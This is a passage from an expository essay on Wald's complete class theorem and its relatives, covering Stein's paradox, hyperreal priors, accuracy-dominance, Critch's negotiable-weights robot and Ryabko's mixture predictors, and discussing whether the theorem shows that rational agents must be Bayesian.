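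### Weights that add up to infinity

Applying Bayes' theorem with equal weight on every value of $\theta$ also gives the plain reading as the estimate. These weights add up to infinity, so they are not a probability distribution, and statisticians call them an *improper prior*. Multiplying them by the likelihood of the reading gives a finite total, which can be rescaled to 1. The result is a bell curve centred on $x$, and its average is $x$. A rule is *generalised Bayes* if, after each observation, it minimises the expected loss calculated in this way.

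For a broad family of problems that includes this one, every admissible estimate is generalised Bayes. *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) proves a similar theorem for forecasters who must give a whole probability distribution for the next observation. Even the rule of always answering 0 for the coin is generalised Bayes, with an improper prior that puts weight $1/p^2$ on each $p$. The rule's risk is $p^2$, so its weighted risk is 1 at every $p$ and totals 1 over the range from 0 to 1, while every other deterministic rule has an infinite total.

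That example is unusually well behaved. With an ordinary prior, choosing the best action after each observation also gives the lowest average risk before any observation. With flat weights on the number line, the plain reading's risk of 1 adds up to infinity. An alternative's total can also be infinite even if its risk is lower everywhere, so comparing totals can fail to show that the alternative is better. A rule can therefore choose the best action by its weights after every possible observation and still have higher risk than an alternative in every state.

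### Stein's paradox

Charles Stein showed in 1956 that this happens in one of the most common problems in statistics. Suppose there are $p$ unknown quantities (here $p$ is a whole number) and one reading of each, with independent errors of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. Flat weights again recommend the readings $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$, whose risk is $p$ in every state. With one or two quantities, no rule dominates this one. With three or more, the rule that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 does:

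$$\hat\theta_{JS}(X) = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\|X\|^2}\right) X,$$

where $\|X\|^2$ is the sum of the squared readings. If ten readings have squares that sum to 20, the factor is $1 - 8/20 = 0.6$, and the rule moves every estimate 40% of the way to 0. The ten quantities need have nothing to do with one another.

Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, give a formula of Stein's from which the proof follows in one line. Applied to this rule, it gives

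$$R(\theta, \hat\theta_{JS}) = p - (p-2)^2\, E_\theta\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right].$$

The expectation is positive in every state, so the risk is always below $p$, though it gets closer to $p$ as the quantities move away from 0. Maruyama and Takemura (2026) calculate in *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* that the risk is exactly 2 if all the quantities are 0. For ten quantities, $p$ is 10, and by the formula the risk is about 6.2 if all ten equal 1 and 9.3 if all ten equal 3.

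The readings as a group are too far from 0 on average, because the expected value of $\|X\|^2$ is $\|\theta\|^2 + p$. Flat weights do not correct this. They strongly favor points far from 0, even though they look neutral about each quantity separately. In ten dimensions, doubling the distance from 0 multiplies the total weight within that distance by 1,024.

The paradox depends on the loss. The James–Stein rule lowers the total error, but it can raise the error for an individual quantity. *Rethinking Mean Square Error* (2024) argues that the paradox is an artefact of judging estimates by squared error. That may be a reason to choose another loss, but the complete class theorem takes the loss as given, so the paradox remains for anyone whose loss is the total squared error.

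With several quantities, the plain readings are still generalised Bayes and a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. They are also extended Bayes, because their expected loss under the bell-curve prior exceeds the minimum by $p/(k^2+1)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Yet the plain readings are dominated, so membership in any of these three wider classes does not guarantee admissibility.

The paradox does not count against ordinary priors, though, because according to Brown and colleagues, some of them have Bayes-optimal rules that dominate the plain readings when there are five or more quantities. For three or more quantities, an improper prior with weights $\|\theta\|^{2-p}$, which favour values near 0, gives an admissible rule that dominates the plain readings.

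The James–Stein rule is itself inadmissible. When $\|X\|^2$ is below $p-2$, its factor is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. Replacing negative factors with 0 gives a rule that dominates it. The improved rule is also inadmissible by the theorem about generalised Bayes rules, because generalised Bayes estimates in this problem vary smoothly with the readings, while the improved rule has a kink where its factor reaches 0.

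### Comparing the shortfall with the prior

Stein had already found a condition that is strict enough to exclude dominated rules. A rule $\delta^*$ satisfies *Stein's condition* (1955) if for every state $\theta$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prior $\pi$ that gives $\theta$ positive probability and for which

$$r(\pi, \delta^*) - \inf_{\delta} r(\pi, \delta) \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \pi(\theta).$$

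The left side is the rule's shortfall, the amount by which its average risk exceeds the lowest attainable. For an extended Bayes rule, the shortfall only has to be small, but Stein's condition requires it to be small relative to the probability of the state in question.

Any rule that satisfies the condition is admissible. If another rule dominated $\delta^*$ and did better by $c$ in state $\theta$, its average risk would be lower by at least $c\,\pi(\theta)$, which contradicts the condition when $\varepsilon < c$. Stein also proved the converse, that every admissible rule satisfies the condition, but he had to assume that the set of rules is compact in Wald's sense and that certain related games have a value.

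*Blyth's method*, the most common way of proving admissibility, applies the same comparison to regions of states and a single sequence of priors. With the bell-curve priors for one quantity and $k = 100$, the plain reading's shortfall is 0.0001, and the prior probability that $\theta$ lies within half a unit of 0 is about 0.004. A dominating rule could therefore be better by at most 0.025 on average in that region. With $k = 1{,}000$ this maximum is 0.0025, and it approaches zero as $k$ grows. The same reasoning works around any other value of $\theta$, so no rule dominates the plain reading.

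With $p$ quantities, the probability of a fixed region shrinks like $1/k^p$ and the shortfall like $1/k^2$. For two quantities, both shrink at the same rate, so these priors can't rule out a dominating rule. Brown and colleagues rule one out by using priors whose weights taper off logarithmically. For three or more quantities, the probability of the region shrinks faster than the shortfall, so a dominating rule is possible.

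On this approach, "Bayesian" still refers to ordinary priors. But a rule qualifies as Bayesian through a collection of priors, and the agent need not hold any of them.

### Finitely additive priors

Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that if an event splits into an infinite sequence of exclusive cases, its probability is the sum of theirs. This rules out a uniform distribution over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each number has probability 0, the total is 0, and if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. A *finitely additive* prior must satisfy the addition rule only for finitely many cases, so it can give each whole number probability 0, the set of even numbers 1/2, and the whole set 1.

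David Heath and William Sudderth proved a complete class theorem for finitely additive priors that does not require compactness. It concerns *extended admissible* rules, which no alternative beats by a fixed margin in every state. Every rule that is optimal for a finitely additive prior is extended admissible, and the converse holds if losses are bounded and the set of rules is convex. In effect, the hyperplane argument still gives a way to average risks, but without compactness and continuity that average need not come from a countably additive prior.

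Requiring bounded losses excludes squared error on the whole number line. Extended admissibility is also weaker than admissibility. For example, running the machine with its guard off is inadmissible but extended admissible, because its risk on sound machines is 0 and no rule has a lower risk there.

Some Bayesians don't see finite additivity as a concession. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, built his theory on it. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) describes his standard of rationality as avoiding decisions that lead to uniformly larger loss than an available alternative, which is very close to extended admissibility.

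### Infinitesimal probabilities

The companion to the finite theorem uses a prior that gives every state positive probability. No ordinary prior can do this when the states are all the numbers from 0 to 1, because it can give positive probability to only countably many states. The most general repair avoids this limit by adding new numbers to the usual number system.

An *infinitesimal* is a number that is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No ordinary number is infinitesimal, but logicians have constructed a system, the *hyperreal numbers*, that contains infinitesimals as well as all the ordinary numbers. The usual arithmetic still works, so twice an infinitesimal is a larger infinitesimal, and 1 divided by an infinitesimal is an infinite number. A *transfer principle* guarantees that statements of a certain basic logical form are true of the hyperreals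 if they are true of the ordinary numbers.

The larger system also has *hyperfinite* sets, which can be infinite but obey the same basic laws as finite sets. Some hyperfinite set contains every ordinary state. Duanmu and Roy apply the hyperplane argument to such a set and obtain a prior with hyperreal probabilities. They prove that a rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when its average risk under some prior of this kind is within an infinitesimal of the best. The result requires no conditions on the states, the actions or the continuity of the risks.

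Duanmu and colleagues, working with Schrittesser, later found the corresponding result for admissibility itself. If the set of rules is convex, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, for some hyperreal prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability.

For example, a forecast of 0 for the probability of heads in a coin toss is admissible but not optimal for any ordinary full-support prior. It is the best ordinary forecast if heads has a positive infinitesimal probability $q$, so that both outcomes still have positive probability. A forecast $f$ then has an expected loss of $f^2 - 2qf + q$, which exceeds the expected loss of the forecast 0 by $f(f - 2q)$. This difference is positive for every ordinary $f$ above 0, since $2q$ is smaller than any such $f$.

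The forecaster would do better by $q^2$ if she could announce the infinitesimal $q$ itself. This is why the theorem compares a rule only with ordinary rules. The restriction is reasonable because nobody can announce an infinitesimal, but it means that an admissible rule may differ from the rule that would be best under the same prior without the restriction.

When the James–Stein rule dominates the plain readings in Stein's paradox, the readings still meet the condition of the first theorem but not that of the second. They meet the first because, if $k$ is infinite, they miss the optimum by only an infinitesimal, however many quantities there are. They fail the second because a dominating rule has a strictly lower average risk under any prior that gives every state a positive probability, even an infinitesimal one.

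Infinitesimals can also help settle questions about ordinary estimates. The Graybill–Deal estimator combines two samples with the same mean by giving more weight to the less variable one. In 1982, statisticians asked whether it was admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators. Duanmu and two colleagues proved that it is, using a hyperreal version of Blyth's method.

### Is a hyperreal prior still a prior?

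A Bayesian can take these results as strong support. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that every admissible estimator is a Bayes estimator for some prior, possibly an improper one, and treats this as a compelling justification of Bayesian methods even for statisticians who judge a method only by its errors in each state. (It also states that every Bayes estimator with finite average risk is admissible. That is too strong, since an operator who is certain that her machine is sound may run it with the guard off.) With infinitesimal probabilities, the match between admissible and Bayes estimators becomes exact for any number of states. Duanmu and colleagues deny that they use a "weakened notion of prior". Their priors are non-negative, add up to 1 and obey the usual laws of probability, in a richer number system. On this view, the theorem failed for infinite problems only because some extreme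 opinions cannot be expressed in ordinary numbers.

A sceptic will point out that each step widened the definition of "Bayesian" until the theorem held. The infinitesimal probability of heads doesn't change the forecaster's behaviour, since she would also announce 0 if she were certain of tails. Infinitesimal probabilities can decide between ordinary options only when the options' expected losses differ by no more than an infinitesimal amount. The general proof shows that a suitable prior exists but gives no method for finding it, so it is little help to someone who wants to choose a rule by first choosing a prior.

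The sceptic's complaint is strongest against improper priors and extended Bayes rules, because those definitions count some dominated rules as Bayesian. The hyperreal theorem avoids this problem, but whether it supports Bayesianism depends on what counts as a prior. A hyperreal prior qualifies if a prior is a consistent way of weighing states against each other. But if a prior has to be a set of opinions that a person could hold and reveal in her bets, some admissible rules have no prior.

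One could try to avoid the dispute by arguing that real problems are finite, because instruments have limited precision and quantities have limited ranges. The original theorem then applies, but the set of admissible rules changes. If the coin's probability of heads must be at least 1/1,000, always answering 1/1,000 dominates always answering 0. If the quantity $\theta$ must lie between −1,000 and 1,000, moving any reading outside that range to the nearer end dominates using the reading unchanged. The finite versions remove the counterexamples by making these rules inadmissible, but still provide no prior that supports them.

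## Which later theorems rest on the same reasoning?

Theorists have since proved similar results about games, degrees of belief, group decisions and forecasting. Most of these results show that an option that nothing dominates is best for some set of weights. The forecasting result instead shows that, for any predictor, some weighted mixture does at least as well for every source in a given set. The theorems differ in what the weights mean and in which assumptions the proofs need.

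### Best responses in games

Wald's statistician plays against Nature. In an ordinary two-player game the opponent is a person, and a player's belief about what that person will do takes the place of the prior. A strategy is a *best response* to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under it. A mixed strategy, which chooses among strategies at random, *strictly dominates* a strategy if it has a higher expected payoff whatever the opponent does. David Pearce proved in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) that in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, a strategy is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

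*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma and derives it from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Let $u(a, \omega)$ be the payoff of strategy $a$ when the opponent plays $\omega$, let $q$ be a belief about $\omega$, and let $\alpha$ be a mixed strategy. Then

$$\min_q \max_\alpha\, E_q\big[u(\alpha, \omega) - u(a, \omega)\big] \;=\; \max_\alpha \min_\omega\, \big[u(\alpha, \omega) - u(a, \omega)\big].$$

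If the left side is positive, some strategy does better than $a$ under every belief, so $a$ is never a best response. If the right side is positive, a single mixed strategy does better than $a$ against every $\omega$, so it strictly dominates $a$. The two sides are equal, so one is positive exactly when the other is.

Demski's three options, worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds, illustrate the equality. Under any belief about the worlds, the better of the two lopsided options beats the middle one by at least 3.5 in expected value, and by exactly 3.5 when the worlds are equally probable. Tossing a fair coin between the lopsided options also beats the middle one by an expected 3.5 in each world, so both sides of the equation are 3.5. Neither lopsided option on its own dominates the middle one. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) warns of such cases, in which a strategy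 is not a best response to any belief even though no unmixed strategy dominates it.

Wald's dominance is weaker than strict dominance because it requires an improvement in only one state. For the machine operator, keeping the safety guard on dominates removing it in Wald's sense but not strictly, and removing it is a best response if the operator is certain that the machine is sound. Because Pearce's lemma uses strict dominance, it holds in both directions without any condition on which probabilities are zero. Pearce also proved a result for weak dominance, in which beliefs must give every opposing strategy a positive probability. This result corresponds to the finite theorem about full-support priors.

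*The Many Faces of Rationalizability* notes that with three or more players, the lemma holds only if a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. The proof assigns weights to combinations of the opponents' strategies, and under those weights the opponents' choices need not be independent.

An opponent's payoffs also limit what a player can reasonably believe about her. If she is rational, she won't play a strategy that is never a best response, so the player can discard any belief that gives such a strategy a positive probability. The player can then rule out any of their own strategies that were best responses only to the discarded beliefs. Pearce called the strategies that survive every round of this reasoning *rationalizable*. Nature has no payoffs, so a statistician can't narrow down a prior this way.

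### The accuracy of credences

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in a proposition A and 0.6 in not-A. These credences are *incoherent*, meaning that no probability distribution matches them, because the probabilities of A and not-A must add to 1. One can measure their inaccuracy by counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adding the squared differences between the credences and these values.

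| Credences in A and not-A | Inaccuracy if A is true | Inaccuracy if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is more accurate than the original in both cases, but so is any other coherent pair with a credence in A between about 0.53 and 0.57. The argument therefore shows that this person has made a mistake, but not how probable A is.

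Bruno de Finetti began the study of dominated forecasts, using squared error to measure inaccuracy. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James M. Joyce used dominance to argue, without appealing to bets or other practical consequences, that credences should obey the laws of probability. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a general theorem for any finite list of propositions and any *proper* measure of inaccuracy, meaning a continuous one for which a person minimises her expected inaccuracy only by announcing her actual credence. Under such a measure, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and any alternative to a coherent forecast is less accurate than it in at least one case.

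The proof is geometrical, and its convexity comes from mixing the possible patterns of truth values rather than from randomising. In the example, the possible truth values are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the line segment between them. The nearest point on that segment to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), at a squared distance of 0.045. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end of the segment by 0.045. De Finetti had shown that, in general, the coherent forecasts are exactly the mixtures of the possible patterns of truth values. Predd and colleagues replaced squared distance with a generalised distance that suits the chosen measure of inaccuracy, and the same kind of inequality holds.

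For measures that are never infinite, the theorem also follows from Pearce's lemma, with the possible patterns of truth values as the opponent's strategies and the forecasts as one's own. The set of forecasts is infinite but compact, and *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the lemma to such sets. Under a proper measure, the only best response to a probability distribution is the forecast that matches it. An incoherent forecast matches no distribution, so by the lemma some random mixture of forecasts strictly dominates it. The Bayes-optimal forecasts are all coherent and form a complete class, so one of them is at least as good as that mixture in every case.

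Both proofs depend on the inaccuracy measure being proper. Absolute error, unlike squared error, is not proper. Under it, someone who is 60% sure of a proposition expects an error of 0.48 if she announces 0.6, but only 0.4 if she announces 1. For any pair of credences in A and not-A, the inaccuracy if A is true and the inaccuracy if A is false add up to 2, so no pair, coherent or incoherent, can dominate another. The argument therefore needs a reason to insist on proper measures, and a sceptic can object that these were chosen to suit people whose credences are already probabilities. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) raise a separate doubt about whether accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good.

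Another difference is that the accuracy theorem starts from credences the person already has, whereas Wald's theorem starts from a plan of action and finds weights the person may never have thought of. The accuracy theorem shows that those credences must obey the laws of probability.

### Plans for changing one's mind

Coherence at one time doesn't settle how credences should change. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in A today and plans to have one of 0.9 tomorrow without learning anything in between. Her squared errors for the two days add up to 0.26 if A is true and 1.06 if it is false. A credence of 0.7 on both days gives 0.18 and 0.98, so it dominates her plan.

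Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) extend this reasoning to real evidence in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. They consider a person who has credences $c$ now, will learn which one of several exclusive propositions is true, and plans to adopt credences $a_E$ if she learns $E$. The plan *conditionalises* if, for every $E$ and every proposition $X$,

$$c(E)\, a_E(X) = c(X \text{ and } E).$$

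If an agent's present credence $c(E)$ in the evidence $E$ is positive, conditionalising on $E$ means updating by Bayes' theorem. The inaccuracy of her whole strategy in a given state is the inaccuracy of her present credences plus that of the credences she would end up with. If her strategy doesn't conditionalise, some coherent strategy that does is more accurate in every state. The proof treats all her present and planned credences as a single list of numbers, then uses the same geometry as the theorem about single forecasts.

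The theorem shows a fault in the combination of today's credence and tomorrow's, which she could repair by changing either. It doesn't show that she must stick to the credences she started with. In the example, a credence of 0.5 on both days gives an inaccuracy of 0.5 whether or not A is true. That is worse than her original plan if A is true, so it doesn't dominate the plan. Pettigrew and Briggs compare her to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying them would have left that person with more money, but it doesn't follow that selling them was irrational after a change of mind.

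They also claimed that no strategy dominates a coherent, conditionalising one, even weakly. Nielsen (2021) gives a counterexample in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*. Suppose there are three possible worlds, and someone has a credence of 0 in the first and 1/2 in each of the others. She will learn whether the first is actual, and plans to become certain of the second if it is. Her plan conditionalises, because both sides of the equation are 0 for that evidence. But a plan to become certain of the first world instead would be more accurate there and equally accurate in the other two. A Bayes-optimal rule could be dominated for the same reason when its prior gave some state a probability of zero. Nielsen rules out such cases by also requiring the plan to give a credence of 1 to whatever she learns.

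The original argument assumes that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew (2020) later generalised it to do without that assumption.

### Weights as influence

A group can also choose among options that its members value differently. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem puts people where Wald put states. In the form that Critch and Russell (2017) give it in *Servant of Many Masters*, the members agree on the probabilities of outcomes and each has a utility function $U_i$. If a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another, then for some non-negative weights it maximises the expected value of

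$$w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n.$$

(Harsanyi himself assumed that the group's own preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. That yields one set of weights for all its choices, whereas Pareto optimality alone yields weights for one choice at a time.)

The proof again uses the separating hyperplane argument, with the members' expected utilities in place of the risks. As before, a policy that is best for some set of weights may not be Pareto optimal if any of them is zero. Critch and Russell state their result as an equivalence, but under their definition of Pareto optimality the converse requires all the weights to be positive. In the earlier *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless another is strictly better for every member. Under that definition the equivalence holds, for the same reason that Pearce's lemma does.

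Critch's main result is about people who disagree on the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the cake's colour.

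A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3 it gives everything to Bob, between 1/3 and 2/3 it halves the cake, and above 2/3 it gives everything to Alice, whatever the colour. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these options tie, but Critch shows that no way of breaking the ties gives both people 27.)

His theorem covers decisions over any finite number of steps, and assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after any observations $o$, the robot's action $a$ maximises

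$$w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] \;+\; w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o, a],$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$ gave to those observations, given the robot's earlier actions. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, halving it 10, and giving it to Bob 1.5. The bet is optimal for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the factors $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ would be equal and the weights would stay in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

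Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which is what Bayes' theorem gives for a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. Critch explains this match in his proof by imagining a coin flip. With probability $w_1$, the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is the one to maximise, and with probability $w_2$, the same holds for Bob's beliefs and utility. A policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is optimal in this imaginary problem, and an optimal policy there updates its probabilities for how the coin landed as observations come in.

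The weights measure how much influence each person has over the robot. Critch calls the coin "merely a fiction". Alice doesn't think there is an even chance that Bob is right about both the cake and whose pleasure matters, and the robot need not think so either. The weights obey Bayes' theorem because Alice and Bob have in effect bet some of their influence on their predictions. A few bad predictions can remove almost all of a person's influence. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights and both thought the colours of successive cakes were independent, and the first five cakes were red, Alice's weight would be 59,049 times Bob's.

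So a number can serve as a prior in the mathematics, and even change as a probability would, without being anyone's belief. The weights in Wald's theorem are more naturally read as beliefs because they belong to states of the world, but the hyperplane argument doesn't establish that they are beliefs. Demski derives both Harsanyi's and Critch's results from the complete class argument, but cautions that a shared derivation doesn't make social utility and expected utility the same thing.

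The choice also need not have been made using the weights. In a comment on his post, jessicata points to Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose Alice's gain plus twice Bob's can be at most 100. The product is highest when Alice gains 50 and Bob gains 25. Weights of 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob make this outcome optimal, but they make every other Pareto-optimal division equally good, so maximising the weighted sum could not have singled it out. As jessicata notes, the same criticism applies to Bayesianism, because people may have arrived at a decision rule without using the prior that rationalises it.

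### Predicting a sequence

Daniil Ryabko's theorems are about a forecaster who sees a long series of symbols and, before each one, gives probabilities for what it will be. A *model* is a probability distribution over whole infinite sequences. A *mixture* gives positive weights that add up to 1 to a finite or countable list of models, and updates them by Bayes' theorem as symbols arrive. The loss of a predictor $\rho$ when the sequence comes from a model $\mu$ is the long-run average

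$$D(\mu, \rho) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, E_\mu\!\left[\log \frac{\mu(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{\rho(x_1, \dots, x_n)}\right],$$

which is zero if the predictor eventually does as well, on average, as someone who knows the true model.

Ryabko (2016) proves in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that for any set of models and any predictor $\rho$, some mixture of models from the set has a loss no higher than $\rho$'s on every model in the set. The theorem places no conditions on the set, whereas Wald needed compactness and continuity, but it does depend on this particular loss. In a later book, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2019) shows that the mixture's total loss over $n$ symbols exceeds that of $\rho$ by at most $8 \log n$ plus a smaller term. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits.

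The result is easy to prove for a countable set of models. If a mixture gives the true model a weight of $w$, it gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the true model does, so its total loss never exceeds $\log(1/w)$. Even with a weight of one in a million, the loss over the whole future is at most about 20 bits, so the average loss goes to zero. This argument doesn't extend directly to an uncountable set, because a mixture can give positive weight to only countably many models.

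One of Ryabko's examples is the set of all sequences of 0s and 1s in which the proportion of 1s approaches 1/3. Each sequence is treated as a model that gives probability 1 to each of its symbols. A predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 has a loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol on all of these sequences. Surprisingly, a mixture of countably many of the models can match it. The sequences have only about $2^{0.918n}$ typical beginnings of length $n$, so the mixture can include one model for each beginning and divide the weight for that length equally among them, which gives a loss of about 0.918 bits per symbol.

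The general proof uses a similar counting argument, with no separating hyperplane. For each length $n$, Ryabko groups the sequences to which a model gives roughly $2^{bn}$ times the probability that $\rho$ does. He then picks models one by one, each time choosing the model whose group adds the most new sequences, as measured by their probability under $\rho$. About $2^{bn}$ models are enough, so each can have a weight of about $2^{-bn}$. These small weights cancel the models' advantage over $\rho$, so the mixture predicts about as well as $\rho$.

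The conclusion also differs, since Wald's theorem finds a prior that makes a given admissible rule optimal, while Ryabko's finds a mixture that is at least as good as a given predictor. In Ryabko's problem there are often no admissible predictors. Suppose a predictor has a positive long-run average loss on some model in the set. Mixing it half and half with that model reduces the average loss there to zero and adds at most one bit to the total loss on any other model, which doesn't change the long-run average. So if no predictor has zero average loss on every model, every predictor is dominated. A theorem about admissible predictors would then apply to nothing, but Ryabko's still shows that the mixtures are an essentially complete class.

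All of this assumes that the sequence comes from a model in the set. If it may come from any source, a natural aim is low *regret*, which is the predictor's average loss minus that of the best model in the set on the same source. Ryabko had also proved that for some sets of models, one predictor has a long-run regret of at most zero on every source, while every Bayesian mixture over the set has a long-run regret above some fixed positive amount on at least one source.

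The two results are compatible because the first applies only to sources in the set. The successful predictor in the second result still obeys the laws of probability, because its forecasts define a probability distribution over sequences. That distribution is itself a model, and someone who gave it a prior probability of 1 would make the same forecasts. The second result therefore shows a failure only of Bayesian reasoning restricted to the original models.

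Ryabko therefore advises forecasters to choose a set large enough to include the true source, even if no predictor can then bring the loss down to zero. This advice fails if the set contains every possible sequence, because the best worst-case strategy is then to give all symbols equal probability forever, whatever has happened so far. A weaker assumption is that at least one model in the set predicts the source with an error that goes to zero, even if that model is not the source itself. Ryabko proves that some mixture's error then goes to zero too.

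## How does the theorem become an argument that rational agents must be Bayesian?

The theorem is about decision rules, but the conclusion people draw from it is about agents. The argument that connects them has four steps:

1. A rational agent does not follow a dominated rule.
2. Every undominated rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.
3. So a rational agent chooses as if she had a prior and minimised her expected loss.
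4. So she has a prior, and should update it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in.

Few people dispute that a rational agent avoids dominated rules. Rougier's only proviso is that the better rule shouldn't take much more effort to compute. If the agent avoids dominated rules and the theorem's conditions hold, her rule has a supporting prior. This gives an *as-if representation*, which describes her choices as maximising expected utility but not how she made them. The disputed step is from choosing as if she had a prior to actually having one.

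### Who draws which conclusion

Wald never used his theorem to argue that rational agents must be Bayesian. Giocoli quotes him as saying in 1939 that he introduced a hypothetical distribution over states because it helped him deduce theorems, and in 1950 that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools". He thought that in many problems a prior either did not exist or was unknown to the experimenter, and he called the minimax rule a reasonable solution for those problems. He had also used priors as a tool in sequential testing, where he based his test on updating the experimenter's prior probabilities after each observation, then proved that it also worked for an experimenter who had none.

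Leonard Savage, a statistician who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, became a Bayesian by another route. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he started from axioms about a person's preferences among acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique probability distribution. Wald's theorem, by contrast, starts from a single undominated rule and may give a range of priors.

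In the second half of his book, Savage tried to justify the standard statistical methods with Wald's minimax rule, but by 1961 he called the minimax theory an acknowledged failure. Dennis Lindley later said that Savage wrote the book during a transition, when he had accepted personal probability but had not yet given up minimax.

Later writers have used the theorem itself to argue for Bayesian methods. *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, a blog post, presents it as a result that could persuade a frequentist, who judges methods by their errors in each state, to prefer Bayesian posteriors to confidence intervals. Rougier tells his students that choosing a Bayes-optimal rule for a full-support prior is a very simple way to avoid inadmissible rules. The advice is sound, but Rougier is recommending a prior as a precaution, not claiming that the statistician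 already has one.

*Coherence theorems*, an Arbital reference page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists Wald's theorem first among results that link consistent behaviour to probabilities and utilities. It states that every non-dominated strategy "can be viewed as" starting from a prior and updating it. This means only that an agent following such a strategy acts as if it were doing so, and the page's claims about very advanced AI are worded just as carefully.

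Demski goes further, claiming the theorem is the best justification of Bayesian decision theory. But when jessicata objected that the theorem rationalises a choice without showing how anyone arrived at it, he replied that he basically agreed.

### Improving an agent's choices instead of exploiting them

Demski prefers the theorem to two better-known arguments. One is the *Dutch book* argument, in which a bookmaker exploits incoherent credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and will pay up to her credence for a ticket worth 1 if the proposition is true. She will pay 1.30 for both tickets, which together pay exactly 1.

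A *money pump* exploits circular preferences. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She pays a penny to trade a pineapple slice for an onion one, then trades onion for mushroom and mushroom for pineapple for free. She ends up with the slice she started with and a penny less.

Demski grants that the Dutch book and money pump arguments are useful in practice, but objects that they rest on hypothetical games that differ from the decisions people actually face. The Dutch book treats belief as willingness to bet, though the two are not literally the same, and the money pump works only if the victim doesn't notice what is happening.

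The complete class theorem lets us show an agent her mistake by pointing to a better rule for the problem she already faces, without introducing an opponent. For example, if the machine operator does the opposite of what the test indicates, following the test would lower her risk whether the machine is sound or faulty.

The economist Charles Manski also wants arguments about actual problems, but he draws a different conclusion. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) considers a farmer who must decide what to plant without knowing prices or yields. The farmer wants a good profit from this choice, and has no reason to care whether it is consistent with choices he would make from other sets of options. Manski concludes that when the farmer has no probabilities to go on, the only prescription that deserves universal acceptance is to avoid dominated actions.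 Maximising expected utility is acceptable but has no special status.

In that paper, Manski criticises the axioms of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern but doesn't discuss Wald's theorem. According to Demski, a later version, *Actualist Rationality*, dismisses the theorem as one more bad argument. Demski replies that it addresses Manski's concerns almost exactly, because the only requirement it places on the agent is the one Manski accepts. The two also agree about money pumps. Manski calls the victim's behaviour "strangely memoriless and myopic", since she treats each trade as if it were the only one.

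One of Manski's own examples shows how much difference the theorem makes. A farmer has three fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. In one state, each field of corn earns 2 and each field of soy loses 1. In the other, each field of corn loses 1 and each field of soy earns 2. An empty field always earns 0.

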